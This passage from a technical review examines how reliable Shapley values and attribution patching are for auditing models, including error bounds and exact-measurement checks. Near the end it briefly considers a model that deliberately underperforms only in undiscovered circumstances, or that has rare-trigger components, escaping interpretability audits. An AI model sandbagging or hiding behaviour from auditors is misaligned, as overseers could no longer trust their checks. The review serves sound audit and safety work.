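Tossing a coin without looking at the model also gives a total of 1. The theorem therefore describes the worst case over all models in the class, and it does not imply that Shapley values are misleading half the time on the models lenders train.

Bilodeau and colleagues have some evidence on more typical cases, from the curves $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. When the baseline is centred on zero and the average of $x^n$ over it is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

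They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. They measured each network's true behaviour by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores were close to random guessing, both at predicting the direction of the network's response and at identifying the features with the strongest response. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better on images. The SHAP scores were estimates, based on 500 subsets and 100 reference examples for the tables and on a coarser method for the images, so sampling error may explain some of SHAP's failures.

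### Questions the theorem leaves open

If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is also reliable for a small enough change in one feature. The theorem does not cover decision trees, because their outputs change in steps, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) reaches a similar result for them. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could plausibly be, and proves that SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general. By the same definition, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions, because the slope at one point does not determine how the function behaves further away.

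The theorem also assumes that the auditor has scores for only one applicant. If the auditor of model D also scores applicants at 35% and 45% against the same baseline, the three scores are −0.10, 0 and 0.10, and the auditor can work out the slope from them. But running the model at those three points would give the same information more directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the auditor state precisely what they want to know, then run the model directly. In the three-feature credit example, two runs are enough to find that replacing the applicant's postcode with the baseline postcode lowers the output from 0.80 to 0.60. For a continuous feature, the auditor can try random values within the range of interest. Suppose the output cannot change by more than one percentage point when the feature moves by 1% of its range, and the auditor wants to detect a one-point change in output within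 a 5% move. If such a change exists, the output differs across at least a fifth of that interval, so 11 random trials have about a 91% chance of detecting a difference. Any change in output proves that the model uses the feature, so the test cannot give a false alarm.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that move together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough for 90% sensitivity. The auditor also needs to know a limit on how fast the output can change, and a tree model has no such limit.

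### How the baseline changes the exact value

Changing the reference applicant changes what the Shapley value measures. In the credit example, the reference applicant differed from the real one in income, debt and postcode. The table adds two other reference applicants for the same model.

| Reference applicant | Baseline output | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| differs in all three features | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
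| has the same debt | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| has the same income | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

All nine scores are exact. Postcode's score doubles when the reference applicant has the same debt, because postcode affects the output only in combination with that debt.

Most analysts use a whole population instead of one reference applicant. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take the correct output for a set $S$ of known features to be the model's average output over people who share those features:

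$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The true distribution of people is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate this average from $N$ records. Let $\phi$ be the correct scores, $\hat\phi_N$ the scores from those records, and $\hat\phi_\infty$ the scores that the same procedure would give with unlimited records. The error then has two parts:

$$\hat\phi_N-\phi=\underbrace{(\hat\phi_N-\hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}}+\underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty-\phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

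Observation bias comes from having too few records. In one example by Zhao and colleagues, the model is $10x_2$ and $x_1$ is an independent feature that the model never uses. The person being scored has $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, and nobody else among the 100 records has $x_1=5$. The average output over people with $x_1=5$ is therefore that person's output, 10, when it should be 0. As a result, $x_1$ gets a score of 5, half of the total.

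Structural bias comes from a false assumption, most often that the features are independent. Suppose $x_1$ is always twice $x_2$, like one price in two currencies. The formulas $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ give the same output for every real case. If both features average zero, assuming independence at $x_1=2$, $x_2=1$ gives them scores of 20 and 1 under the first formula, and 2 and 19 under the second. The conditional average gives each feature 10.5 under both formulas. Drawing more feature orders doesn't reduce structural bias or observation bias. Simplifying assumptions reduce observation bias because they need less data, but they tend to increase structural bias.

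Zhao and colleagues call the 20-to-1 split an error because they want scores to reflect what each feature reveals about the output. An auditor who asks whether the formula itself uses a prohibited input $x_1$ would learn more from that split than from two equal scores of 10.5. Conditional averages can also give a large score to a feature the model never uses, if it is correlated with one the model does use.

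Conditional averages also do not prevent the reversed rankings of correlated features described earlier. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if two such features have equal causal effects, every model in which one ranks higher has an equally accurate counterpart in which the other does. In its experiments with equal effects, the ranking flipped about half the time at every level of correlation. Those experiments used a mode of the SHAP library that only approximates the theoretical definition.

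### Irrelevant features with high scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare exact Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

The main example is a decision tree with four yes/no inputs. It outputs 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. Changing feature 1 alone leaves it at 0, while changing any one of the others turns it to 1. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant to this prediction, but its exact score is 0.172, while the others score −0.120 each. The scores use the average output over all 16 possible inputs as the baseline. Learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the average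 output from 3/16 to 3/8 if nothing else is known, and from 1/4 to 1/2 if one or two of the other features are already known to be 0. It has no effect only when all three are already known to be 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no inputs, on every possible input.

| Problem | Share of functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
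|---|---|---|
| an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| a relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| an irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The shares of functions look alarming mainly because a single bad prediction out of 16 is enough to count a function. The survey also weights every possible function equally, so it tells us little about how often trained models have these problems. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for functions with any number of yes/no inputs, but leaves their frequency to further research.

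The nonzero scores are also less damaging to an audit than they seem. In the example, feature 1 decides the output for people who differ only slightly from the one being scored, and an auditor looking for a prohibited input would want to know that. Zero scores for relevant features are more damaging. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give a two-feature example. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it outputs −0.5 if $x_2=0$ and 1.5 if $x_2=1$. For the input (1, 1), only $x_1$ matters, since changing it moves the output from 1 to 1.5 and changing $x_2$ leaves the output at 1. But $x_1$ raises the average output by 0.25 if it enters first and lowers it by 0.25 if it enters second, so its exact score is zero. The score of $x_2$ is 0.25.

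The model in this example outputs a number, so the example also answers the objection that the earlier work treated class labels as if they were numbers. Marques-Silva and colleagues add another example with continuous inputs.

Another reply is that the problem lies in the function $v$, not in Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues this, and Marques-Silva and colleagues now accept it. Their replacement sets $v(S)=1$ if fixing the features in $S$ guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the decision tree, feature 1 then scores zero and the other three score ⅓ each. However, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* finds that the proposed replacements are at least as hard to compute as the original. Marques-Silva and colleagues' software therefore checks the guarantee only against a sample of data, which introduces a different kind of approximation error. Its rankings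 had almost nothing in common with SHAP's on standard data sets, but the two methods measure different things, so this disagreement alone does not show which is more useful. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes SHAP as provably lacking in rigour and presents logic-based methods as the alternative.

### Rao's trilemma

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues that no regulation can simultaneously secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao defines an explanation as a function $g$ that approximates the model $f$. The Kolmogorov complexity of $g$, written $K(g)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If $g$ matched $f$ on every input, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not be more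 complex than $g$. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it on at least one input.

To get from there to the trilemma, Rao has to show that the difference is large. He takes the smallest amount by which any output could differ from the correct one, and asserts that it exceeds any negligible level once the model is complex enough. This doesn't follow, because the smallest possible difference depends on the scale of the outputs, not on the model's complexity. If a credit model reports probabilities to four decimal places, the smallest possible difference is 0.0001 however complex the model is. Even if one added an arbitrarily complicated pattern of changes in the fourth decimal place to a simple formula, the formula would still explain the result almost perfectly.

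A weaker version of the trilemma still holds. Rao's counting argument about randomly chosen functions is valid for short explanations, though not for the full range he states. For almost every yes/no function of 20 yes/no inputs, any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits (roughly 24 kilobytes) is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. So a regulator cannot promise short, accurate explanations for every conceivable model. But models trained on real data are far from random, and the argument sets no minimum error for any particular model.

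The definitions also fit audits poorly. Program length is a poor guide to readability, since a short cipher program can be impossible to follow and a long table of postcodes and interest rates can be easy to read. The definitions also treat an explanation as a function that imitates the model, which describes LIME's linear surrogate but not a set of Shapley values. If the output barely varies near an applicant, the constant "about 0.30" counts as a simple and accurate local explanation, even though it doesn't show which features matter.

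Rao accepts that an explanation can be simpler if it only has to cover one region, the inputs that occur in practice, or one stated purpose. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary for people who write assurance cases, concludes from this that anyone who claims an explanation is accurate should specify which inputs the claim covers, and that someone should monitor whether the system still receives such inputs. It warns that an adversary or a change in the population could push the system into the region where the explanation doesn't match the model.

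### Consequences for an audit

The score of zero for model D takes two runs to compute and has no approximation error. An auditor could report it with a tolerance of zero and 100% confidence and still miss that the applicant's predicted risk rises with debt. A tight bound on approximation error therefore limits only the first of the three gaps between a quickly computed explanation and the truth.

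An exact score may not answer the audit question, so the auditor has to settle the question before choosing the method. If the question is whether a different postcode would change the decision for this applicant, the auditor should change the postcode and run the model. If the question is how much postcode adds to the applicant's score compared with other borrowers, a Shapley value is suitable, provided that the report identifies those borrowers and explains how absent features were filled in. However small the stated error is, the explanation an owner reports may still not be honest, because the owner may have picked a convenient baseline.

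## How far gradient estimates miss inside language models

Attribution patching involves no random sampling, so running it twice on the same prompts gives the same scores with the same errors. The errors arise because a gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in a component's activation, while a patch usually makes a large change. Over a large change, the response can level off, steepen or reverse. The known bounds on this error depend on quantities that an auditor cannot measure reliably, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who ran both attribution patching and the exact experiment on models small enough to allow it.

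### The error as missed curvature

A patch changes a component's activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$. If $M$ is the output measure, such as the log-probability of the correct next word, the patch's exact effect is $\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, and attribution patching estimates it as $\hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$.

Now imagine applying the patch gradually, with $f(t)=M(a+t\delta)$ and $t$ running from 0 to 1. The estimate $\hat\Delta$ equals $f'(0)$, which is correct if the slope never changes. If the slope changes at a constant rate $c$, it is $f'(0)+ct$ at stage $t$, and its average over the whole patch is $f'(0)+c/2$. The estimate is therefore wrong by $c/2$. In terms of the model, $c=\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. The rate $c$ can itself vary during the patch, which adds a remainder $\Phi$:

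$$E=\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),\qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le\frac{L_3\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

Here $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature can change along the patch. Doubling the size of a patch doubles the estimate, quadruples the curvature term and multiplies the bound on the remainder by eight.

Zhang and Wang (2026), who set out this decomposition in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimated $L_3$ by measuring the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95% of those in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. With the true $L_3$ it would have held every time, so the three points must have missed places with higher curvature. Unlike the sampling bound for Shapley values, this bound therefore cannot be reported by an auditor as a guarantee.

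A poor choice of $M$ can make attribution patching fail for every component. Some researchers use the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from its normal one. This is zero for the unpatched model and can never be lower, so its slope there is zero in every direction, and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided the problem by measuring task performance instead.

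### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives. The first is saturation, where the activation starts in a region where the response is almost flat. An attention head spreads its attention over the positions in the text, with weights that add up to 1. If only one position's score changes, its weight is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ measures how heavily the head weights that position relative to all the others combined. At $z=6$ the weight is 0.998. A patch that lowers $z$ to −2 reduces the weight to 0.12, so the head almost stops attending to that position. But the slope at $z=6$ is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.02.

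Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys (the vectors a head compares to set its weights) takes less computation than two forward passes. On a factual prompt in the language model Pythia-12B, the fix removed most of the pronounced false negatives among attention components.

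The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly and indirectly, through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To reduce this problem, a method called GradDrop blocks the route through one layer at a time, recalculates the estimate, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the total, 1.22, by 23 to get 0.053. This is about half the true effect, but the component is much less likely to disappear from a ranking. GradDrop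 needs one extra backward pass per layer.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes. Cancellation also tends to depend on the exact prompts, so averaging over many prompts makes it less of a problem.

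Attention can also hide a component's importance through self-repair, in which other parts of the model make up for a change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for an attention score can nearly vanish even though the attention weight matters a great deal. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both carry the name "Mary". Raising one position's score takes weight from the other, but the head still reads "Mary" and the output stays the same. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight, the slope with respect to the score is

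$$s_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k s_k\,g_k\Big)$$

This is zero whenever all the positions that receive attention have the same $g$. In the example, patching one score exactly would also show no effect, so a better approximation would not help. The auditor would have to change both scores together.

### The comparison by Syed and colleagues

In 2023, Syed and colleagues published one of the first direct comparisons between attribution patching and activation patching. They used both methods to score the connections between components in a small transformer that completes Python docstrings, the descriptions programmers attach to their code. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated ($R^2 = 0.27$). From a best-fit line with a slope of 0.531, they concluded that attribution patching made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the outliers they examined, the effect levelled off as the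 patch progressed, so extrapolating from the initial gradient overestimated the total. In saturation, by contrast, the gradient starts out too flat, so the estimate is too small.

Despite these errors, attribution patching recovered known circuits (sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour) better overall than a much slower algorithm based on exact patching. To recover a circuit, a method only has to rank the circuit's parts above the others, and the ranking can be correct even when the scores have large errors. The reference circuits were also imperfect, because researchers had worked them out by hand. Good circuit recovery is therefore weak evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

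*Weight Patching* (2026) replaces a component's weights instead of its activation, and compares the exact effects with gradient estimates on six tasks. The two methods agreed on about two-thirds of the 20 most important attention heads. For neurons, the exact method took about one to twelve days of computing, and the gradient method took about a minute or less.

### Testing the estimates on larger models

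Zhang and Wang made the broadest comparison of effect sizes, covering GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks with known answers. The first is name resolution, the task with John, Mary and the bag. The second is factual recall, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in". In the third, called "greater-than", the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. Zhang and Wang altered the name resolution prompts by swapping a name, and the other prompts by replacing one word or piece of a word with a random one.

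The main measure is the average absolute error on the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects across all heads. For example, if the effects run from 0 to 1 and the top five average 0.6, estimating zero for all five gives an error of 60%.

Zhang and Wang also tested a correction that adds the missing curvature term, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. One can compute this term without writing out the huge matrix $H$ by differentiating the gradient in the direction of the patch. The correction takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching. They also tried a simpler correction, only for the curve of a neuron's own activation function, but the error rose above 750%. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patch. The curvature from those layers was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature and had almost no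 correlation with it ($r=0.04$).

A single correction assumes that the curvature at the start continues throughout the patch. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and remeasures the slope and curvature at each one, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$. The attention weight from the saturation example shows why remeasuring can matter. The table also includes a patch that starts from $z=2$ and whose exact effect is the same.

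| Change in $z$ | Exact change in weight | Gradient estimate | One correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.92 |
| from 2 to −6 | −0.88 | −0.84 | −3.40 | −0.91 |

For the patch that starts from 2, the plain estimate is nearly right by luck. A single correction changes it to a drop of more than 1, which is impossible for a weight.

Zhang and Wang tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table shows the top-five error for half of them.

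| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | greater-than | 7% | 0.6% | not reported |
| GPT-2 | name resolution | 18% | 12% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | name resolution | 20% | 8% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | name resolution | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | greater-than | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | factual recall | 53% | 50% | 49% |
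| Gemma-2-9B | factual recall | 61% | 57% | 57% |

The Gemma-2-2B result is the best in the study but one of the less secure. The task requires the model to read a two-digit year as a single unit, but Gemma splits such numbers in two. Zhang and Wang say this is why they did not test the other methods on Gemma. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error, as in the second row of the attention example.

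The task made more difference than the model. Across five models, the error on factual recall was between 42% and 69%, and the five-step correction reduced it by less than a quarter in every case. Using too few steps cannot fully explain the remaining error. Integrated Gradients, applied along the patch, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps increases, but its error on name resolution in Pythia-410M was 17% with 10 steps and 18% with 35. On factual recall in the three smaller models, its errors were 32% to 64%, within half a percentage point of those from the five-step correction. Both methods should converge on the exact effect, so the remaining error might come from limited numerical precision, or from some difference between the patch that the gradients represent and the one that the experiment carried out.

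Errors of this size affect which components an auditor would investigate. For name resolution in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching's top five heads included 78% of the five heads with the largest exact effects. For factual recall in the same model, they included only 46%. In Pythia-410M the figure was 31%.

A low median error across all components can hide a poor shortlist of the most important ones. The median relative error for Pythia-410M's attention heads was 4%, but the top-five error on factual recall was 69%. These percentages have different denominators and are not directly comparable, but an auditor who saw only the median would expect a far better shortlist than the method produced. GIM, a modified gradient designed to counteract self-repair in attention, reduced the median error for Pythia-410M's heads from 4.4% to 2.6% in one test, but its top-five error was higher than attribution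 patching's in 12 of 13 comparisons. Zhang and Wang note that GIM's designers had a different goal, the accuracy of whole circuits.

The error also depends on the component being measured. In two Pythia models, the median error was about 35% for neurons measured before their activation function but only 4% to 6% after it, because the later measurement point leaves out that function's curve. For the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, the median error was 42% in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia-410M. Kramár and colleagues had recommended exact patching for large components like this, which is often practical because there are few of them.

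### The reliability score

The curvature term also gives some warning of which estimates are wrong. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score that compares this term with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. Despite the name, a high score means low reliability. Computing the score requires no exact patching. In the attention example, the score is about 4 for the patch that starts from 6 and about 3 for the one that starts from 2. The warning is correct for the first patch but a false alarm for the second, whose estimate is within 5% of the exact effect.

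Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components (about 1,440), and 36% of those (about 520) had bad estimates. It caught 89% of all the bad estimates and missed about 60. An auditor could then patch only the flagged components exactly, which would save more than half the work of patching everything. About 3% of the estimates for the unflagged components would still be bad.

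These rates may not carry over to another audit. In a separate test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of the components, and correcting their estimates reduced the median error by just 10%. If about 16% of the estimates were bad, as in the first test, the score must have missed more than half of them. Detection was much better when Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the quarter with the smallest exact effects. An auditor can exclude components by patch size, but excluding them by exact effect would require already knowing the exact effects.

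### Head L4H11

Zhang and Wang ranked all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 over 50 prompts. The study's clearest false negative is L4H11, a head that detects repeated words. Earlier research had identified it as part of the circuit for name resolution, which requires detecting that one name occurs twice.

| Method | Effect of L4H11 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (exact) | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
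| One correction | 0.404 | 12 |

Attribution patching underestimated this head's effect by a factor of 4.4. An auditor who exactly patched only the 20 highest-ranked heads would never have tested it. The overall figures would not have revealed the omission, because those 20 included 19 of the 20 most important heads.

The reliability score for L4H11 is the size of the correction divided by the original estimate, $(0.404-0.174)/0.174=1.32$. This is far above the threshold of 0.3, so an auditor using the score would have tested the head. But the score was much too low as an estimate of the error, which was actually 3.4 times the original estimate. The correction recovered 0.230 of the missing 0.591, and the remainder term accounts for the other 0.361.

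Errors like this do not necessarily shrink when the auditor adds more prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. The components' errors tended to be in the same direction, and those with large errors on one set of prompts also had large errors on another. Averaging over prompts therefore leaves much of the error, as does repeating a Shapley estimate with the same 200 reference applicants.

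### Robot-control models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) applied both kinds of patching to two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instructions in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that was not there, and deleting the instruction. The output measure was the gap between the model's predicted movement and the recorded one. They patched the attention output of whole layers, and ran the exact experiment on a selection of those layers.

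For GR00T N1.7, the estimates were almost proportional to the exact effects, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 (p = 0.49), which is no evidence of a relationship. These two values imply about 60 comparisons, enough to rule out a strong correlation but not one of about 0.3.

The worst errors for π0.5 came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were slightly positive, at most 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.097, and slightly improved the agreement between the two rankings. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the estimates are worse in early layers because more non-linear steps follow those layers.

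GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 build movements by a similar process, so an auditor who had tested gradient estimates only on GR00T N1.7 might reasonably have trusted them on π0.5. There, the estimates would have given the wrong direction for the effect of telling the robot to go right instead of left. A successful test on one model is therefore not enough to justify using the estimates on another.

### Larger models and unfamiliar behaviour

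All of these comparisons used models far smaller than frontier models. Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues went up to 32 billion. The results show no clear trend with size. On name resolution, the error was similar for GPT-2 and for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters. On factual recall, the error was 52% for the smaller Gemma 2 model and 61% for the larger one. But the models also differ in design and training, so these figures can't be extrapolated to a much larger system. Measuring the error in a larger model under audit would require exact patching of at least a sample of that model's components.

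The prompts were also short, usually one sentence, and most changes affected one word, but Kramár and colleagues also tested a pair of unrelated passages and found the shortcut only somewhat less effective. Audits of frontier models may involve long conversations or records of an AI agent's work, where the two versions differ in many places. Each extra difference can make the patch larger, and the curvature error grows with the square of the patch's size.

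A harder problem is that researchers knew in advance which behaviour they were looking for. If a model deliberately underperforms only in circumstances that nobody has discovered, the auditor cannot construct the pair of prompts that patching needs. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can show which components process the person, but not which ones establish that the answer should be a country. Similarly, comparing a request for attack code with a request for harmless code could miss the components the model uses to write both.

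Even exact patching can make an important component look minor. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, patching a head that normally adds 1.0 to the correct answer's score would lower the score by only about 0.3, and a perfect estimate of the patching effect would match that figure. If the backup compensated completely, the patching effect and the estimate would both be zero.

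## Using a few exact measurements to check the rest

An auditor who has scored every component with attribution patching can usually patch a small share of them exactly. To learn how much the ranking missed, the auditor has to include some components that look unimportant. Kramár and colleagues point out that measuring only the top of the ranking exposes false positives but not false negatives, because it skips the components that the estimates ranked low, such as GPT-2's head L4H11.

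### A bound on the largest missed effect

Kramár and colleagues propose a way to do this without patching the low-ranked components one at a time:

1. Set aside the $K$ components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their example) for individual patching.
2. Draw a random subset of components, including each one with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. Patch the whole subset in a single run and record the change in output. Repeat many times, choosing a prompt pair at random for each run.
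3. For each component outside the top $K$, subtract the average change in the runs that left it alone from the average change in the runs that patched it. The difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is $\theta$ or more, using Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages.
5. Report the smallest $\theta$ that the test rejects for every component outside the top $K$, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence.

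The null hypothesis in this test is that the ranking has missed something large, rather than the usual one of no effect. This matches the starting presumption of a safety case.

Suppose $p$ is 3% and the auditor makes 10,000 runs. About 300 of them patch any given component. If the output change has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03. For a component with an observed difference of 0.02, the auditor can rule out effects above 0.06 at 90% confidence, 0.09 at 99% and 0.11 at 99.9%.

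The reported bound has to hold for the component with the worst result. Among 10,000 components with no effect, the largest observed difference would be about 0.12 by chance alone, which raises the 99% bound to about 0.19. Four times as many runs would halve the bound. The confidence level needs no adjustment for the number of components, because if some component has an effect of $\theta$, the bound can fall below $\theta$ only if that component's own test gives a wrong result.

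In one test on a single prompt pair, the bound settled near the largest real false negative fairly early. In another, on a set of prompts with no large false negative, it kept falling with more runs. The diagnostic uses the least compute relative to exact patching when there are many prompts. Patching 1,024 components on each of 120 prompt pairs takes about 123,000 runs, while each run of the diagnostic needs only one pair.

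### Components that act only together

The bound relies on the assumption that patching a set of components changes the output by roughly the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues work out what happens if pairs of components interact. Let $\sigma_{nn'}$ be the extra change when someone patches $n$ and $n'$ together, beyond the sum of their two effects. The expected estimate for component $n$ is then

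$$I(n)+p\sum_{n'\neq n}\sigma_{nn'}$$

Many small interactions can add up. If a component's own effect is 0.10 and it has an interaction of −0.003 with each of 1,000 others, the expected estimate is 0.01 at $p=3\%$ and 0.07 at $p=1\%$. An auditor can therefore repeat the diagnostic with a smaller $p$ and treat any large shift in the estimates as a warning.

The auditor can also miss heads that back each other up. Suppose patching either of two heads alone changes nothing, but patching both lowers the output by 1. At $p=3\%$, a run that patches one head also patches the other 3% of the time, so each head's expected difference is 0.03, no larger than the standard error in the example. The auditor could correctly report that no unlisted component has an individual effect above 0.19 and still miss a pair on which the behaviour depends. With 1,000 runs instead of 10,000, there is a 41% chance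 that no run patches both heads.

Testing pairs directly is practical only for small sets. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, but the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B form about 103 million. A larger $p$ would patch more pairs per run but increase the bias from interactions, and Kramár and colleagues found that larger values gave consistently worse estimates.

The t-test also assumes that the measured changes are roughly normally distributed. They looked that way on inspection, but Kramár and colleagues say that a bootstrap, which resamples the measured runs, may be more reliable, though it takes more computation. A rare joint effect can skew such data.

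Even a perfect bound would apply only to the average effect over the chosen prompts. A component with an effect of 1 on one prompt out of 120, and none on the others, has an average effect of 0.008. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to a particular name. If an auditor is looking for behaviour with a rare trigger, averaging could hide the component that detects the trigger.

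### Correcting the estimates with Guided-AP

The diagnostic puts a limit on what the ranking could have missed but doesn't change the estimates. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for others. It relies on gradient errors tending to go in the same direction. If a representative sample of the estimates for one prompt is about 0.03 too low, most of the other estimates for that prompt probably are too.

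The single-prompt version makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It sorts the components by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and measures eight components from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 to every unmeasured estimate, and uses the remaining 192 measurements on the largest estimates. The median works better than the mean because a few errors are very large. If three sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the mean is 0.15, which is far too big a correction for a typical component.

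Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same computing time on exact measurements of the largest estimates, with no correction. The table shows how much lower Guided-AP's average error was. In the agreement task, the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Name resolution | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
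| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17% | 18% | 14% |

The error was already small before these reductions. On 30 factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, the summed error of plain attribution patching was 1.8% of the summed effects. Measuring the largest estimates reduced it to 1.7%, and Guided-AP reduced it to 1.2%. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it cannot single out one overlooked component. Its main benefit to an auditor is more accurate effect sizes.

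The correction can increase the error if the measured components are not representative. For example, an auditor who has already measured the components with the 256 largest estimates could use their median error to correct the rest. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task. In Gemma-2-9B, it nearly doubled on name resolution and rose by 80% on subject–verb agreement. The errors in the largest estimates are therefore a poor guide to the errors in smaller ones.

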